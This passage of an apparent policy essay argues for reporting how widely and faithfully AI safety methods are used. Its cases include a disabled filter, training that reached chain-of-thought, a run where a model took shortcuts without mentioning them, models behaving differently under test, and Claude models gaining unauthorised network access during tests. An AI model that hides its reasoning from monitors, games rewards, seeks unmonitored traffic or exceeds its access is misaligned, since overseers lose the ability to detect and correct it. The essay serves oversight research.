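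The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Someone who calculated penetration from the filters' logs could have got 100%, because the unfiltered exchanges weren't recorded there. The denominator has to come from another source, such as a count of all requests that reached the model.

The gap may have done no harm. Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although they would not have seen anything the Claude model missed. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. Its February 2026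 risk report had not considered the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

### Training that reached the model's reasoning

Several developers want to monitor their models' written reasoning, so they try to keep it out of the training reward. Fidelity problems are easiest to see in this practice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. During training, a model becomes more likely to do whatever the reward function scores well. If the score depends on the written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

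Google has some evidence of what happens otherwise. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without properly doing the task. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

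| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many silent shortcuts at the end as at the beginning (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). A manager relying on a monitor that searched the reasoning for such words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

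In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that this kind of monitoring requires keeping the reasoning out of the reward, although a single pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Anthropic has exposed production models' written reasoning (their chain of thought, or CoT) to the reward during training several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. The 8% figure below originally comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

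| Models | Share of training affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end | Technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% for Mythos Preview | Another technical error |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | Accidental leak into the reward |

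The first row is better described as a failure of adoption, because Anthropic had not clearly decided to follow the practice. The later rows are failures of fidelity. A clearer policy would have helped with the first but would not have revealed the software errors. Exposure may not have fallen between the last two rows, since 2.7% is a lower bound.

An average can hide where a practice broke down. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, the exposure occurred in three parts of the training: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and technical tasks. If the error affected every episode in those areas, fidelity was 92% overall but zero in all three. Someone monitoring an agent that does office work would need to know the figure for that area.

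The consequences for Anthropic's models are unclear. Redwood's author thinks these models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that other features of their training are mainly responsible. He also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring reasoning when it assessed risk, and believes it takes more care with safeguards it does rely on. He credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but this is an outsider's impression, and there is no published percentage to compare with Anthropic's.

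Poor fidelity can also make a method harmful. The usual calculation omits this possibility because it assumes that partial delivery brings a smaller benefit or none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes faulty training data that was supposed to teach Mythos 5 to flag certain undesirable behaviours. The model instead began to learn some of those behaviours, and Anthropic caught and fixed the problem during training.

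### Why use and effectiveness need separate figures

The argument for publishing figures on use is that unused and ineffective methods need different remedies, benchmarks can't distinguish between them, and developers can collect the figures without too much burden.

The incidents support the claim about remedies. A more accurate filter would not have protected Anthropic's contractor traffic, because no filter was running there. Penalising talk of shortcuts more heavily would not have fixed Google's training run, and would probably have hidden more of the shortcuts. In both cases, somebody had to find out how the method was running before choosing a repair. Facebook likewise had to deliver Infer's bug reports at a better time rather than refine the analysis.

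If nobody has tried to put a method into use, researchers could simply say so, because there is no implementation outcome to report and no failure to explain. This would address the objection some researchers will raise, that their work isn't meant for use yet. A paper may test an idea on a small model to learn whether it works at all, and a rule that every paper must report adoption could push people towards minor improvements to existing filters.

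Early papers can still help later users judge feasibility. A company that rents a model from someone else can't use a method that needs access to the model's internal activity, and a method that works only during training can't protect a model already in use. Authors know these limits from the start and can state them in a sentence or two. It would be reasonable to expect them to report more once they recommend a method for real products, or once a developer cites it as a reason to think a model is safe.

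### What benchmarks leave out

Anthropic's filters would have got the same benchmark score whether or not they were running on contractor traffic. A monitor would likewise get the same score whether a developer had installed it on one product out of ten or on all ten. Better benchmarks would estimate more accurately what the method can do, but they would not measure whether it is used on the other nine products.

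A more serious difficulty is that the benchmarks may be poor, in which case nobody knows how effective the method is either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may behave differently when they do. In a review included in the report, Claude pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. If the benchmarks are poor, usage figures might show only how far an unproven method has spread, and readers might mistake its popularity for evidence that it works.

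That is a good reason never to publish figures on use alone, but they are still worth reporting because coverage limits the benefit even when effectiveness is uncertain. Suppose a monitor checks 40% of sessions and harm is equally likely in all of them. The monitor can't directly prevent more than 40% of the harm, however well it works. If researchers know only that it stops between 10% and 60% of the harm in the sessions it checks, it prevents between 4% and 24% overall. Without the coverage figure, the range would be 0% to 60%.

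The limit is less informative when someone is trying to get around the method. Redwood's author argues that safeguards against a misbehaving model are roughly as strong as their weakest point, since a capable model might discover which traffic nobody monitors. For such threats, a developer should describe the uncovered traffic as well as report its size.

Records of use can also improve estimates of effectiveness. A developer that knows when and where a monitor ran can compare incidents with and without it. If the developer chose its riskiest products first, the comparison will make the monitor look worse than it is. The Dutch comparison of surgical patients probably had the same problem in the other direction, making the checklist look better than it was. Adding the monitor to products in random order would avoid this, but only if the developer also records which products had it running.

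### What the figures would cost

Checking fidelity can take little work. Redwood's author thinks one person could have noticed the exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. He knows the field but hasn't seen Anthropic's systems, and he describes his account of what happened inside the company as wild speculation, so these estimates are guesses.

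His proposal to inspect 100 random samples is easy to check, assuming that an inspector recognises exposed reasoning whenever it appears:

chance of finding at least one exposed episode = 1 − (1 − share exposed)^100

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|
| 8% | More than 99.9% |
| 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A small sample would therefore almost certainly have caught the largest error but not the smallest. Anthropic now aims to keep exposure below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 random episodes and find no exposure. Software could do most of this reading. Redwood's author suggests changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and checking whether the reward changes.

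Searching for rare incidents takes more work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. It then searched roughly 481 million, using a simple scan to select 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

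This shows that a large developer can search its records on a huge scale, though not that a small one would have the resources to. It also shows the value of preparing data for someone else. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and staff noticed them only while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Secrecy and outside checks

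Developers have reasons to keep their practices private. Competitors could copy a cheap and effective safeguard, attackers could use a list of unprotected products, and journalists could write unflattering stories about failures that developers openly report. Many developers don't answer even simple questions. The AI Agent Index team gave companies four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

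Other projects have had more success. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports for the 2025 transparency index, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. For the previous edition, developers released new information relevant to an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Developers may leave some information unpublished because nobody has asked for it in a standard form, rather than to keep it secret.

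If publishing details would be dangerous, a developer can give them to an auditor, who publishes only a figure or a conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. An auditor on these terms could report that a filter covered between 90% and 95% of requests without naming the products that lacked it. A developer can also fix a gap before publishing the details, as Anthropic did with its contractor traffic.

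The terms of access affect how much readers should trust the result. For METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a review that a company can veto is generally weak evidence, because readers never see the reviews that the company blocks.

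In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access. Their tasks would include verifying that Anthropic follows its safety practices. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't do this job because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff.

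These objections to treating METR as a regulator are serious, but they matter somewhat less for checking figures on use. Two auditors with the same logs should get nearly the same penetration rate, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a risk is low. The company would still decide which logs an auditor saw, though. A second auditor or a legal right of access would be a better safeguard than making the first auditor's relationship with the company closer or more distant.

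Voluntary reporting also puts candid developers at a disadvantage. The Next Web observes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A reader who counts published failures might conclude that Anthropic is the least careful developer, when it may only have looked harder for failures or disclosed more of them. The same disincentive to admit failures may help explain why Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist.

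It would be fairer for one auditor to collect the same figures from every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies.

### Too few adopters for statistics

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so researchers can't estimate precisely how a change in price or staff training affects adoption. They also can't learn much by correlating engineers' opinions of a method with its use, as health researchers do with hundreds of therapists.

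A single developer, however, can calculate penetration or fidelity from millions of requests and training episodes, regardless of how many other companies exist. The results describe what happened at that company, which is often what a regulator or a customer wants to know.

The 133 million unfiltered exchanges at Anthropic all resulted from one setting, so they are a single example of how a filter can fail to run and don't show how often other companies make the same mistake. To learn about causes from so few examples, researchers need a careful account of what the developer intended in each case, what its systems did, how long the problem lasted and how somebody noticed it. Other developers can then check for the same fault, and Anthropic says this is partly why it publishes these failures.

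### Methods that are easy to adopt

If funders or journals reward adoption, researchers may favour methods that companies would have wanted anyway. A filter that prevents embarrassing headlines at little cost will spread faster than a test that might delay a release. Companies might also run a method on one small product and advertise that they have adopted it.

Suppose five developers each handle a fifth of all sessions and have the same incident rate. All five adopt a cheap filter that prevents 2% of incidents. Only one adopts an expensive monitor, which prevents 30% of that developer's incidents, or 6% of the total. A ranking by adoption would put the filter first, with 100% adoption to the monitor's 20%, although the monitor prevents three times as many incidents.

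The example is an argument against ranking methods by adoption, but it depends on knowing the adoption figures. A funder who saw only that the monitor prevented 6% of incidents might think it was nearly useless. A funder who also knew that it prevents 30% where it runs, and that four developers have refused it, would ask why. If the monitor costs too much, the funder could pay for research to make it cheaper. If developers could afford it but gain nothing from preventing harm to outsiders, a law may be the better remedy. Reports should therefore include both the number of developers who adopted a method and the reasons developers gave for rejecting or abandoning it.

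### Who could report what

No single group has all the information. Researchers who devise a method know how it is supposed to work but seldom see it in use, while developers can see it in use but have a stake in the result.

| Who reports | What they could report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of a method | Essential settings; the access, staff time and computing power it needs; known attempts to deploy it | They usually can't see inside other companies |
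| Developers | Coverage, with the denominator; changed settings; periods when the method was off; reasons for dropping it | They may overstate use or overlook traffic that bypasses the method |
| Auditors | Whether settings and logs match the developer's claims; how much they could see, and on what terms | They depend on access and may lack staff or independence |

Authors could start reporting use now, since their part needs little more than an extra paragraph in a paper. When they work for the company that uses the method, as with Anthropic's classifiers, they could also state which products it covers. Otherwise they could ask the companies they know of about their use of the method and report any that did not answer.

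The most useful first step for developers would be to list every place where a safeguard is supposed to run but doesn't, with the size of each gap and the date it closed. Such a list would have been more informative about Anthropic's filters than an overall percentage, and compiling it might have led the company to find the contractor traffic sooner. Surveys of staff opinion can wait, since there is little evidence from health care that such ratings predict use.

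Auditors would need to work quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's risks from automated research, published on 5 November 2026, covered the models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. A developer can change a filter's settings in an afternoon, so each figure should be labelled with the date and model version it describes, and developers should update it whenever they release a model or change a safeguard.
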